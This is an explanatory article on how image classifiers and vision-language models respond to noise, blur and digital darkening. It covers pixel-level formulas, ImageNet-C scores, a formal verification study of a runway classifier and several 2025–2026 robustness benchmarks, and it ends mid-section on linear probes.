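# Image classifiers under noise, blur and darkness

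## What noise, blur and darkening do to a digital image

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations using a large set of labelled photographs. Many classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when someone adds random noise or blur to a picture, but keep most of it when someone darkens the same picture by computer. However, classifiers often misclassify photographs taken in real low light, and the strongest recent models withstand noise far better than the networks in which researchers first saw this pattern.

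Noise, blur and darkening can all make a picture look worse to a person, but they change its pixel values in quite different ways.

### From picture to label

A camera sensor counts photons, and the camera turns the counts into a grid of pixels. In an ordinary colour picture, each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Classifiers commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

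The classifier turns those numbers into one score per category. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three categories: cat, dog and ship. Each category has four weights and a constant. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The other two scores are far lower, so the answer is "dog". The softmax formula then converts scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become roughly 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. People read these as probabilities, but a classifier is not necessarily right 87% of the time when it outputs 0.87.

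Real classifiers stack many such steps. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, then applies more filters to the results, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, and repeatedly mixes information between them. A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text. It need not have a fixed list of categories, so the tester has to pose a question and decide which answers count as correct. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes the question "Is there a cushion in the image?"

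The usual measure of a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring category matches the correct label. In symbols, it is P(f(x) = y), where x is an image, y is its label and f is the classifier. Top-1 error is 1 minus top-1 accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 82% is a fall of 8 percentage points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measure classifiers' accuracy on corrupted images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They apply a corruption c to every image x, measure the probability P(f(c(x)) = y) that the classifier f gives the correct label y, and average over many kinds of c. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies these corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. A corruption is a change, such as noise or blur, that isn't designed for a particular model. In an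 adversarial test, an attacker instead searches for the small change that most harms a given classifier, so the test measures worst-case rather than average performance.

### The formulas

Let x be a pixel value divided by 255, so it runs from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and let x′ be the value after the change.

**Gaussian noise** is x′ = x + σε. The program draws ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, afresh for every pixel and colour channel, and σ sets the strength. It then clips anything below 0 or above 1 back to the limit. YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, sets σ at 0.08 for the mildest of five severity levels and 0.38 for the harshest. (Some authors quote the variance, σ², instead. A variance of 0.01 is a σ of 0.1.)

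**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights, known as a kernel, follow a two-dimensional bell curve:

G(m, n) = exp(−(m² + n²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ²

Here m and n count pixels across and down from the centre, and σ is a width in pixels, unrelated to the σ in the noise formula. Sliding a kernel over an image and summing the products is called convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name. Training sets the weights in a network, while the weights in a blur are fixed and sum to one, so the average brightness does not change. In the ImageNet-C code, σ ranges from 1 to 6 pixels. Gaussian blur is one of the benchmark's extra corruptions; the main set instead includes defocus blur, which averages over a disc.

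**Darkening** has no single definition. The simplest version is scaling, x′ = αx, with α between 0 and 1. Another is subtraction with clipping, x′ = max(0, x − d). In the lecture notes *Image Processing I*, Nayar (2022) darkens a picture this way by subtracting 128 from every value on the 0 to 255 scale, but calls division by two "low contrast".

The third version imitates a shorter exposure. Stored pixel values are not proportional to light, because image files use a curve that gives more of the available levels to dark tones. Park and colleagues first undo the curve approximately, by raising x to the power 2.2. They then multiply by 2 to the power −ΔEV, where each unit of ΔEV (a photographer's "stop") halves the light, and re-encode with the power 1/2.2. Put together, the steps are

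x′ = (2^(−ΔEV) · x^2.2)^(1/2.2) = 2^(−ΔEV/2.2) · x

which is scaling again, with α = 2^(−ΔEV/2.2). Losing two stops, or three quarters of the light, multiplies the stored values by about 0.53. To get down to α = 0.1 takes about 7.3 stops, which leaves 1/158 of the light. The standard encoding curve departs from a pure power near black, so the match is only approximate there, but for most purposes scaling and exposure reduction are the same operation with different dials. Subtraction really is different.

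**Contrast reduction** pulls every value towards the image's mean m: x′ = m + c(x − m), with c between 0 and 1. This equals cx + (1 − c)m, which scales the image and then adds a uniform grey. ImageNet-C includes it, with c from 0.4 down to 0.05. The benchmark also has a corruption called "brightness", but it only makes images brighter, as YAMLE's copy of the code shows, so a good score on it is weak evidence about performance on dark images.

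### Six pixels

The example is a row of six grey pixels that crosses a dark area with a thin bright line in it, then a mid-grey area. The table gives the pixel values after each change, as whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 54 | 200 | 58 | 120 | 124 |
| Scaling, α = 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Subtracting 128 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
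| Contrast reduction, c = 0.1 | 96 | 96 | 111 | 97 | 103 | 103 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 65 | 21 | 210 | 86 | 100 | 132 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 pixel | 59 | 89 | 117 | 111 | 110 | 119 |

The scaled row would look almost black on a screen, but its structure remains. The line is still four times as bright as the first pixel, and multiplying the row by ten gives 50, 50, 200, 60, 120, 120. Rounding removes only small differences, such as the one between 50 and 54. Scaling by 0.1 leaves about 26 of the original 256 levels, so no restored value is off by more than 5. Software that keeps fractions instead of rounding loses essentially nothing.

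Contrast reduction keeps the same differences between pixels as scaling does, but it adds a constant level of grey. This changes the ratios, so the line is now only 1.16 times as bright as the first pixel. Anyone who knows c and m can reverse it, again up to rounding. Subtraction loses much more information. Five of the six pixels are now zero, and no later processing of that row can recover which of them was 50 and which was 124.

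For the noisy row, the six draws of ε were 0.6, −1.3, 0.4, 1.1, −0.8 and 0.3, and σ = 0.1 amounts to 25.5 levels. The first pixel was slightly darker than the second and is now much brighter. Anyone who knew the draws could subtract the noise and recover the row. Without them, there are six known values and twelve unknowns, the six original values and the six draws. Noise affects small differences between pixels more than large ones. The errors of two pixels combine to a standard deviation of 25.5 × √2, or about 36 levels, so a true difference of 4 levels is reversed about 46% of the time, while a difference of 150 almost never is. As a result, noise hides faint texture but leaves strong edges visible. Smoothing the image afterwards is an imperfect remedy because, as Nayar points out, it spreads the noise around and removes detail.

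The blurred row uses the weights 0.055, 0.244, 0.402, 0.244 and 0.055, which come from collapsing a kernel in Taylor University lecture notes to one dimension. The row is extended past each end with its mirror image. Blurring lowers the bright line from 200 to 117, and it is no longer the brightest pixel. Blurring also raises the dark gap beside it from 58 to 111, which nearly erases the gap.

Blur involves no chance, so reversing it can recover coarse structure, but it fails for fine detail. Suppose a second row of pixels alternates between 81 and 121. The same blur turns these into alternating values of 101.48 and 100.52, and after rounding every pixel is 101. A plain grey row of 101s gives the same result, so nobody could tell from the output which row went in.

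The effect of Gaussian blur depends on spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. The blur multiplies the height of a brightness ripple of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). At σ = 3 pixels, ripples 6 pixels long keep less than 1% of their height, and ripples 60 pixels long keep about 95%. The blur therefore removes fine detail but leaves broad shading nearly intact.

### Digital darkening is not real low light

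All of the darkening above starts from a finished, well-lit photograph. A photograph taken in a dark room is also noisier, because photons arrive at random. *Image Sensing* (Nayar, 2022) models the number of photons a pixel collects with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel collects λ photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √λ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is λ/√λ = √λ, which falls as the light dims.

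If a pixel in daylight collects 10,000 photons, the random variation is about 100, or 1% of the signal. Darkening the finished picture by computer to α = 0.1 reduces the signal and the variation by the same proportion, so the variation is still 1%, apart from rounding. If the scene itself darkens by the same amount, 7.3 stops, the pixel collects about 63 photons, and the variation is about 8, or 13%.

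Reading out the sensor adds another error, called read noise, which does not shrink as the scene dims. If a pixel collects λ photons on average and the read noise is equivalent to r photons, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes λ/√(λ + r²), and in very dark areas r² is larger than λ. Turning up the gain in the camera or brightening the file afterwards doesn't help, since either one multiplies the noise along with the signal.

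Two pictures can be equally dark on average and hold very different amounts of information. Real low light is closer to darkening plus noise than to darkening alone, and a classifier that handles darkening alone may still fail when there is also noise. Park and colleagues separate the two cases by making a noise-free dark version of each picture and another with simulated sensor noise.

### Why "severity 3" is not an amount of damage

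Benchmarks usually grade each corruption from 1 to 5, but the grades aren't comparable across corruptions. In the ImageNet-C code, severity 3 of Gaussian blur means σ = 3 pixels. The third of Park and colleagues' five darkening levels is a loss of 6 stops, or α of about 0.15. A blur width can't be converted into a loss of light. Each scale's designers picked steps that seemed reasonable for that corruption.

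Degradations with the same name can differ between programs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the levels do not match.

One possible fix is to match corruptions by how much they change the image, but the result depends on how that change is measured. Becker and colleagues apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to a set of photographs and measure the change at every severity level in several ways. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, reflects the average squared change in pixel values and is lower for bigger changes. At severity 3 it is 22.9 decibels for Gaussian blur, 15.8 for Gaussian noise and 14.4 for contrast reduction, which makes contrast reduction the largest change of the three. Another measure, LPIPS, compares pictures by the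 responses of a neural network and is higher for bigger changes. It is 0.51 for noise, 0.40 for blur and 0.34 for contrast reduction, which makes contrast reduction the smallest change.

The six-pixel row has the same problem. Scaling changed the values most, by a root mean square of 103 levels, compared with 43 for blur and 21 for noise, yet it was the change that multiplication could almost entirely reverse.

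Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the same corruption. This stops the hard corruptions from dominating the average. It works well for ranking classifiers but not for ranking corruptions, because AlexNet's error divided by itself is always 100%.

A comparison of darkening and noise also needs to state the strength of each. Darkening with α below about 1/510 rounds every pixel to zero, so no classifier can do better than guess, whereas noise with σ = 0.01 is hard to see. Darkening does more damage at these settings, but the result at other settings depends on α and σ. The most informative tests vary both over a wide range or use strengths at which human observers do equally well.

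## Tests on images degraded by computer

These tests are easy to run because a computer can degrade thousands of photographs by an exact amount. Many follow the design of ImageNet-C, which tests noise and blur well but darkness poorly. The evidence on darkening therefore comes mostly from later, smaller studies.

### ImageNet-C and its scores

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to photographs that researchers keep out of training, fall into four groups:

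- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons, and impulse noise is a coloured version of the scattered black and white specks that bit errors can cause. Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which gives 75 degraded versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the same corruptions, because they want to measure how well a network classifies images with unfamiliar damage.

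A classifier's score on one corruption is its error relative to AlexNet's, with both summed over the five severities:

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

CE is the corruption error, E is the classifier's error, A is AlexNet's error, and the small numbers give the severity of the corruption. A classifier with a CE of 100 makes as many mistakes as AlexNet, and one with a CE of 50 makes half as many. The mean corruption error is the average CE over all 15 corruptions.

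ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, scores 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness. Each score is its error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of those with changed brightness, so ResNet-50 misclassified about 71% (0.80 × 88.6%) and 32% (0.57 × 56.5%) respectively. ResNet-50's error rate on clean images is 23.9%, so noise raised it by about 47 percentage points and changed brightness by about 8.

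The table lists errors converted in the same way for most of the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich publish the scores as whole numbers, so the converted errors could be off by about half a point.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's score | ResNet-50's error (%) | Points lost by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | – | 24 | – |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 53 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 50 |
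| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 49 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 47 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 38 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 37 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 37 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 23 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 8 |

The conversion changes the order of some corruptions. JPEG compression has a higher score than defocus blur (77 against 75) but caused far fewer errors (47% against 62%). Brightness has both the lowest score and the lowest error rate. ResNet-50 made more than twice as many errors on noisy images as on images with altered brightness, although the score for noise is only 1.4 times as high (80 against 57).

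The brightness row doesn't show how classifiers handle darkness, because this corruption only brightens images. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, so the benchmark covers one effect of taking a photograph in the dark, but not the darkness itself.

The ImageNet-C corruption closest to darkening is contrast reduction. ResNet-50 lost about 37 points on it, roughly as much as on defocus or motion blur. The settings are harsh, and at the strongest, c = 0.05, the full range of 256 levels shrinks to about 13. Still, contrast reduction is largely reversible, so the size of the loss shows that the brightness row can't be generalized to every change that treats all pixels alike.

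Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether newer networks were more robust or only more accurate, by subtracting each network's clean error before taking the ratio. AlexNet scores 100 on this measure by definition and ResNet-50 scores 105, so corruption raised the newer network's error slightly more. Gaussian noise, for example, raised AlexNet's error by 45 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 47. ResNet-50 still classified noisy images more accurately, but only because it was much more accurate on clean ones.

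There were already signs that this could change. ResNeXt-101, a larger network with a related design, lowered the mean corruption error from ResNet-50's 76.7 to 62.2, and the relative score to 80.1. Every network in the study dates from 2018 or earlier, so the table is a historical record of the classifiers on which researchers first saw the pattern.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, alters images much less and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. The same conversion from AlexNet's figures gives ResNet-50 a rate of about 14% under faint Gaussian noise, 6% under motion blur and 3% under changes in brightness. The order is the same as in ImageNet-C, although the rates are not quite comparable, because the benchmark compares each noisy image with the clean original but each blurred or brightened image with the previous one in a gradual sequence.

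### Early tests that darkened the images

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) included darkening in its tests. Lohn was interested in safety certification, the process by which regulators approve software for aircraft or cars. Critics often call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well in familiar conditions and fail suddenly outside them. Lohn wanted to know whether accuracy drops suddenly or declines gradually.

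Lohn altered 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs with ten kinds of manipulation, each at ten strengths. The manipulations included three types of blur, three types of noise, darkening, brightening and black patches that hide part of the picture. Lohn then ran the altered photographs through five convolutional networks without retraining them: VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3, Xception and ResNet-50.

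Lohn darkened the images by subtracting up to 220 from each pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. At the maximum, every pixel that started at 220 or below turns black, including all six in the example row, and no pixel ends up brighter than 35. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 150 levels, or σ = 0.59 on a 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.38 at the harshest setting of ImageNet-C. The widest Gaussian blur had a σ of 10 pixels, compared with 6 in ImageNet-C.

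Lohn's plots show accuracy falling in a roughly straight line under Gaussian blur, then levelling off well above random guessing. Most of the other manipulations pushed accuracy lower. The curves for darkening and brightening varied most between networks, in both shape and height. The two VGG networks were comparatively stable, Inception did poorly, and ResNet-50 and Xception behaved much like each other. Under noise, though, Inception and Xception were the comparatively stable ones.

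Inception held up fairly well against noise and badly against darkening, contrary to the general pattern that noise hurts classifiers and darkness doesn't. All the networks tested were convolutional, and their developers had trained them on ImageNet, so the type of network and the training photographs can't fully explain the difference. Some detail of the design or training was responsible, but Lohn's experiment wasn't designed to identify it.

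Lohn concluded that networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests, since accuracy mostly declined gradually. That seems fair for the average over many images, but it's less reassuring for any single image, where the label is either right or wrong. Lohn also chose the strengths of the degradations by eye, aiming for a range from slight to substantial but not debilitating for people, and ran no human trials to check them. Comparing the darkening and noise curves therefore depends on Lohn's judgement of what counts as equally bad.

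A year later, Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021), in *AQuA*, measured which kinds of damage affect a classifier, as a first step towards detecting frames too degraded to classify early on. Security and traffic cameras produce many poor frames, and analysing the unusable ones wastes computing power.

One study tested ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on distorted ImageNet photographs. It measured brightness on an index where 1 means no change, lower numbers mean underexposure and higher numbers mean overexposure. Accuracy was about 90% on unaltered images, fell only a little for modest brightness changes in either direction, and dropped steeply once the index passed 1.25. Even slight motion blur or defocus blur lowered accuracy, and the decline was almost linear as blur increased. Four other classifiers showed similar trends.

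Clipping is a plausible explanation for the steep drop on the bright side. If the index multiplies the pixel values, as it does in common image software, then at 1.25 every value above 204 becomes 255, the maximum, and the detail in skies, snow and white fur disappears. Multiplying by a number below 1 never pushes a value past the limit. Brightening a picture by some factor can therefore destroy more detail than darkening it by the same factor, which is another reason to consider the two separately.

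Paul and colleagues also checked whether images that look worse to people are harder for a classifier. They used BRISQUE, a program that predicts how bad a picture looks to a human viewer, and compared its scores with the classifier's confidence in the correct label. For motion blur the rank correlation was only 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The classifier gave one photograph with barely visible motion blur a wrong label at 41.6% confidence, which is high for a choice among 1,000 categories. Slight blur can therefore cause many more errors than heavy darkening, even though the darkened pictures look much worse.

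### A mathematical proof for a runway classifier

A test on sample images shows only how the classifier handled those images. In formal verification, which is stricter, a program takes one image and a set of permitted changes and tries to prove that no change in the set would alter the label the classifier assigns. The program ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no result because it ran out of time.

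Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied this method to a prototype from the aircraft maker Airbus. The classifier takes a small greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels from a taxiing plane and sorts it into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It was right on 1,145 of 1,342 test images, or 85.3%, and the researchers tried to verify those 1,145. (Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products.)

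They defined three sets of permitted changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

- In the brightness set, every pixel shifts by the same amount b, which may be anything from −β to +β.
- In the noise set, every pixel may shift by its own amount, up to ε in either direction.
- In the contrast set, every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level grows or shrinks by the same factor c.

For brightness and noise, the analysis finished in time for 1,097 images. With brightness shifts of up to 0.5, half the range, the program proved 958 images safe and found counterexamples for the other 139. With noise of up to 0.05, a tenth of that size, it proved only 235 safe, found counterexamples for 325 and reached no answer for the other 537. When the noise limit rose to 0.1, it proved only 14 safe.

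Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness. Their numbers support this, but part of the result follows from the definitions. A uniform brightness shift of 0.05 is one of the changes in the noise set with ε = 0.05, so any image that passes the noise test must also pass the brightness test at the same limit, whatever the classifier. Noise therefore could not have come out as the milder of the two. The researchers' actual finding is the size of the gap. Most images passed the brightness test at a limit ten times as large as the noise limit at which at least 30% failed.

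"Noise" here means the worst possible pattern of pixel changes. The verifier searches for that pattern and can adjust each of the 1,024 pixels independently, whereas a random draw of Gaussian noise will almost never produce it. The noise result is therefore about adversarial attacks and is only indirect evidence about grainy photographs.

The brightness test is milder than real darkening by subtraction because its formula adds b without clipping. With b = −0.5, a pixel at 0.2 becomes −0.3 instead of 0, so all the differences between pixels survive. The runway images are already fairly dark (the researchers use 0.2585 as their mean pixel value), so subtracting 0.5 with clipping would turn most of a typical image black. The 958 proofs therefore do not show that the classifier works at dusk.

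The results for contrast were worse than the headline suggests. With c between 0.5 and 1.5, the program proved 839 of the 1,145 images safe. With c between 0.1 and 1.9, it proved only 241 safe and found counterexamples for 901. Some of those counterexamples may involve increased rather than reduced contrast, but they fit with ResNet-50's large loss of accuracy on the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C. Changes that apply one simple rule to every pixel do little harm up to a point, but much more beyond it.

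### Finding camouflaged animals

The clearest recent example of the usual pattern comes from a task next door to classification. In camouflaged object detection, a network has to mark which pixels belong to an animal that blends into its surroundings. Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, took 2,026 test images from an existing collection and applied eight corruptions at five severities, with the settings written out:

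- darkening by scaling, with α from 0.85 down to 0.30
- contrast reduction with the same factors
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 to 40 levels, or σ of about 0.03 to 0.16
- Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.8 to 2.5 pixels
- motion blur over 3 to 11 pixels
- fog, rain and JPEG compression

The measure is the Dice score, which compares the area P that the network marks with the animal's true area G. It equals twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|), so a perfect outline gets 1 and a complete miss gets 0. The table gives the average score over the five severities.

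| Network | Clean | Darkening | Contrast reduction | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.549 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.523 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.649 | 0.646 | 0.477 | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.614 |

Darkening barely affected SINet-v2 and lowered the other networks' scores by between 0.018 and 0.039. Noise lowered the scores of SINet-v2 and ZoomNet by 0.168 each and PFNet's by 0.204. The score of Sayem's own network, RobustCODLite, fell less under noise and blur than the others' did, but Sayem had trained it on the same eight corruptions, so its results don't show how it would handle corruptions it hadn't been trained on.

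Sayem attributes the gap to the task. A camouflaged animal differs from its background only in faint texture and a thin outline. Darkening scales the brightness on both sides of that outline together, while noise and blur wipe the outline out. This explanation is convincing, but it also means that the task exaggerates the gap, because a network that only has to tell a toucan from a pelican can use large, obvious shapes.

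The results also depend on the range of settings tested. In Sayem's darkest images, pixel values are 30% of the originals, which leaves roughly 77 of the 256 brightness levels. The strongest contrast reduction, also 0.30, lies near the mild end of the ImageNet-C range. This probably explains why reducing contrast is almost harmless in Sayem's benchmark but as bad as blur in ImageNet-C. The three networks that Sayem took from other researchers are all built around ResNet-50, so the 2026 benchmark mostly confirms a result about an older design.

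### A counterexample from plant disease

Darkening harmed one recent classifier nearly as much as noise did, while blur had a mild effect. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) built a very small convolutional network, with about 290,000 parameters, to diagnose diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd on farmers' phones. It sorts a photograph into one of 12 categories, such as "potato late blight" or "healthy radish leaf". They trained it on their own photographs from Bangladesh, without first training it on ImageNet.

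On clean test images the network was right 99.57% of the time. Mandal and colleagues then applied five kinds of damage at five severities.

| Change | Accuracy at severity 5 (%) | Mean accuracy, severities 1 to 5 (%) | Mean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 67.8 | 91.9 | 7.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 64.1 | 90.4 | 9.2 |
| Darkening | 23.2 | 65.9 | 33.7 |
| Noise | 20.2 | 63.4 | 36.2 |
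| Brightening | 23.9 | 56.4 | 43.2 |

At the strongest setting, the network did almost no better on darkened images than random guessing, which would be right about 8% of the time with 12 categories of similar size. Blur had little effect until the last step, with accuracy still above 90% at severity 4. Noise also caused a sudden drop, from 97% accuracy at severity 2 to 67% at severity 3. Brightening reduced accuracy the most overall and was the only change for which the researchers report trouble from the first level, where accuracy was already down to 90%.

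Mandal and colleagues blame the training photographs. They took all of them under controlled lighting against a plain background, so the network was never trained on large changes in exposure or strong sensor noise. Moderate blur, however, leaves the texture of a diseased patch intact at the scale that matters. Unlike these training photographs, ImageNet's come from many cameras and were taken in all sorts of light.

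The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The sweep covers one network trained on one collection, and that network differs from ResNet-50 in several ways. It is tiny, it was not trained on ImageNet, and its task depends partly on colour, since yellowing is a symptom. Any of these differences could make it sensitive to brightness. Retraining the same network with randomly darkened and brightened copies of the photographs would be a straightforward check. Mandal and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy but leave it for later work.

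Whatever the cause, the result rules out the claim that digital darkening is harmless to all convolutional networks. At best, it is harmless to networks whose training, design and task prepare them for it. This kind of training set is not unusual, because a company or laboratory that photographs its own products or samples under fixed lamps would create one.

### Vision-language models

The networks described so far are mostly convolutional, and many are old. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 newer systems, all vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each has openly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). The study does not include the large commercial models.

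Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of change to the images, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. Models then answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures. MMBench, which supplied 869 questions, is the more useful of the two question sets here. Nine models answering without written reasoning got about 88% right on clean images and about 41% right with no image at all, by guessing from the wording. A change that completely destroyed the picture would therefore lower accuracy by about 47 points. The other question set, MMMU-Pro, is harder but is a weak test of vision, because the pictures raised accuracy by only 12 points.

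Saxena and colleagues darkened images by multiplying the pixel values by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. Average accuracy did not fall at the first two settings, but it fell by 1.6 points at the last. It also did not fall when they darkened images along a curve, raising each pixel value, between 0 and 1, to the power 1.3 or 2. Glass blur, which scrambles pixels over very short distances as frosted glass does, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points even at its mildest setting.

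A separate list in the paper seems to contradict this, giving the Qwen family a loss of 4.0 points for a strong change in "brightness". But when the images were darkened to a tenth of their brightness, 2.7%, 4.0% and 2.5% of the three Qwen models' answers switched from right to wrong. The net loss can't be larger than these shares, so the average loss from darkening is at most 3.1 points. The 4.0-point loss may come from brightening, which the benchmark tests separately with factors of up to 2.5.

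The table compares the four families on MMBench. The darkening row gives the share of answers that switched from right to wrong, which is an upper limit on the loss in accuracy.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening to a tenth | at most 3.1 | at most 4.7 | at most 3.9 | at most 6.6 |
| Glass blur, mildest | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Shot noise, strongest | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
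| Zoom blur, strongest | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Upsampling, strongest | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

The tests added Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10. The mildest setting caused no loss, but it is only a quarter as strong as the mildest noise in ImageNet-C, where σ is 0.08. Even the strongest setting is only slightly above 0.08. It isn't among the five most harmful strong changes for any of the nine models, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model loses at most 5.7 points from it. These results show that the models can handle light noise, which older networks might also have handled.

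Shot noise is the tougher test. Its strength is set by a "scale" of 25, 10 or 5, where lower means noisier. If the scale has its usual meaning, it is the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel collects. With 5 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is √5, or about 2.2, even in the brightest parts of the picture. In a mid-grey area, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, three times that of the strongest Gaussian noise. Individual models lost about 5 to 14 points at this level.

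The Qwen models and Gemma 3 lost much less to noise than ResNet-50 did. Shot noise in ImageNet-C cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to about 27%, a loss of around 65% of its correct answers. The Qwen models lost about 11% of the advantage that the picture gave them, and Gemma 3 lost about 29%. The comparison is rough because the noise settings differ and a multiple-choice question is much easier than picking one of 1,000 categories. A model can answer "Is the animal indoors or outdoors?" from a picture far too grainy to reveal the breed of dog. Still, the difference is large enough that easier questions probably don't account for all of it.

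Larger models were not reliably more robust. InternVL3.5 with 14 billion parameters lost about 11 points under strong shot noise, while Qwen3-VL with 4 billion lost less than 7. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not clearly help either. Averaged over all 133 settings, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.8 points with reasoning and about 1.9 without, and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 3.0 with reasoning and about 2.5 without.

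These models still lose very little accuracy when a picture is darkened to a tenth of its brightness. Blur still lowers accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the type. Gaussian blur isn't among the five worst strong changes for any model, but its radius was at most 2.5 pixels, compared with 6 in ImageNet-C. The effect of noise has changed the most. Light noise is now harmless, and heavy noise is a moderate problem for some model families and a larger one for others.

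Upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, did more harm than noise or blur, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points at the strongest setting. Elastic stretching of small regions lowered them by 23 to 29 points. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect that the vision transformers inside these models depend on the arrangement of pixels within each patch, which resampling and stretching disturb but darkening does not. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

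A change can keep all the information in a picture and still leave it in a form that the model handles badly. Inverting the colours replaces each value v with 255 − v, and doing it again restores the picture exactly, yet it lowered the score by 10.1 points. Turning the picture upside down is just as easy to undo and lowered the score by 10.3 points, although some questions about position may have a different answer when the picture is upside down. These results, from two of the simplest changes tested, count against the explanation that darkening is harmless because it destroys so little information.

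The severity labels were also unreliable. Glass blur did less harm at higher settings. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest level, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest, so testing only the strongest setting would have missed the largest drop. The setting controls the width of a smoothing step, so a wider blur may smooth over the scrambled pixels. Across all the graded changes on MMBench, about 30% of the sequences did not show a steady fall in scores as severity rose.

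All of these scores depend on more than vision, since the model also has to turn what it extracts from the picture into the right answer. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied where that process goes wrong. A typical vision-language model has three stages: an encoder that converts the picture into numbers, a connecting layer that translates those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Chandhok and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on the output of each stage. If the probe can identify the object, that stage's output still contains the information needed to do so.

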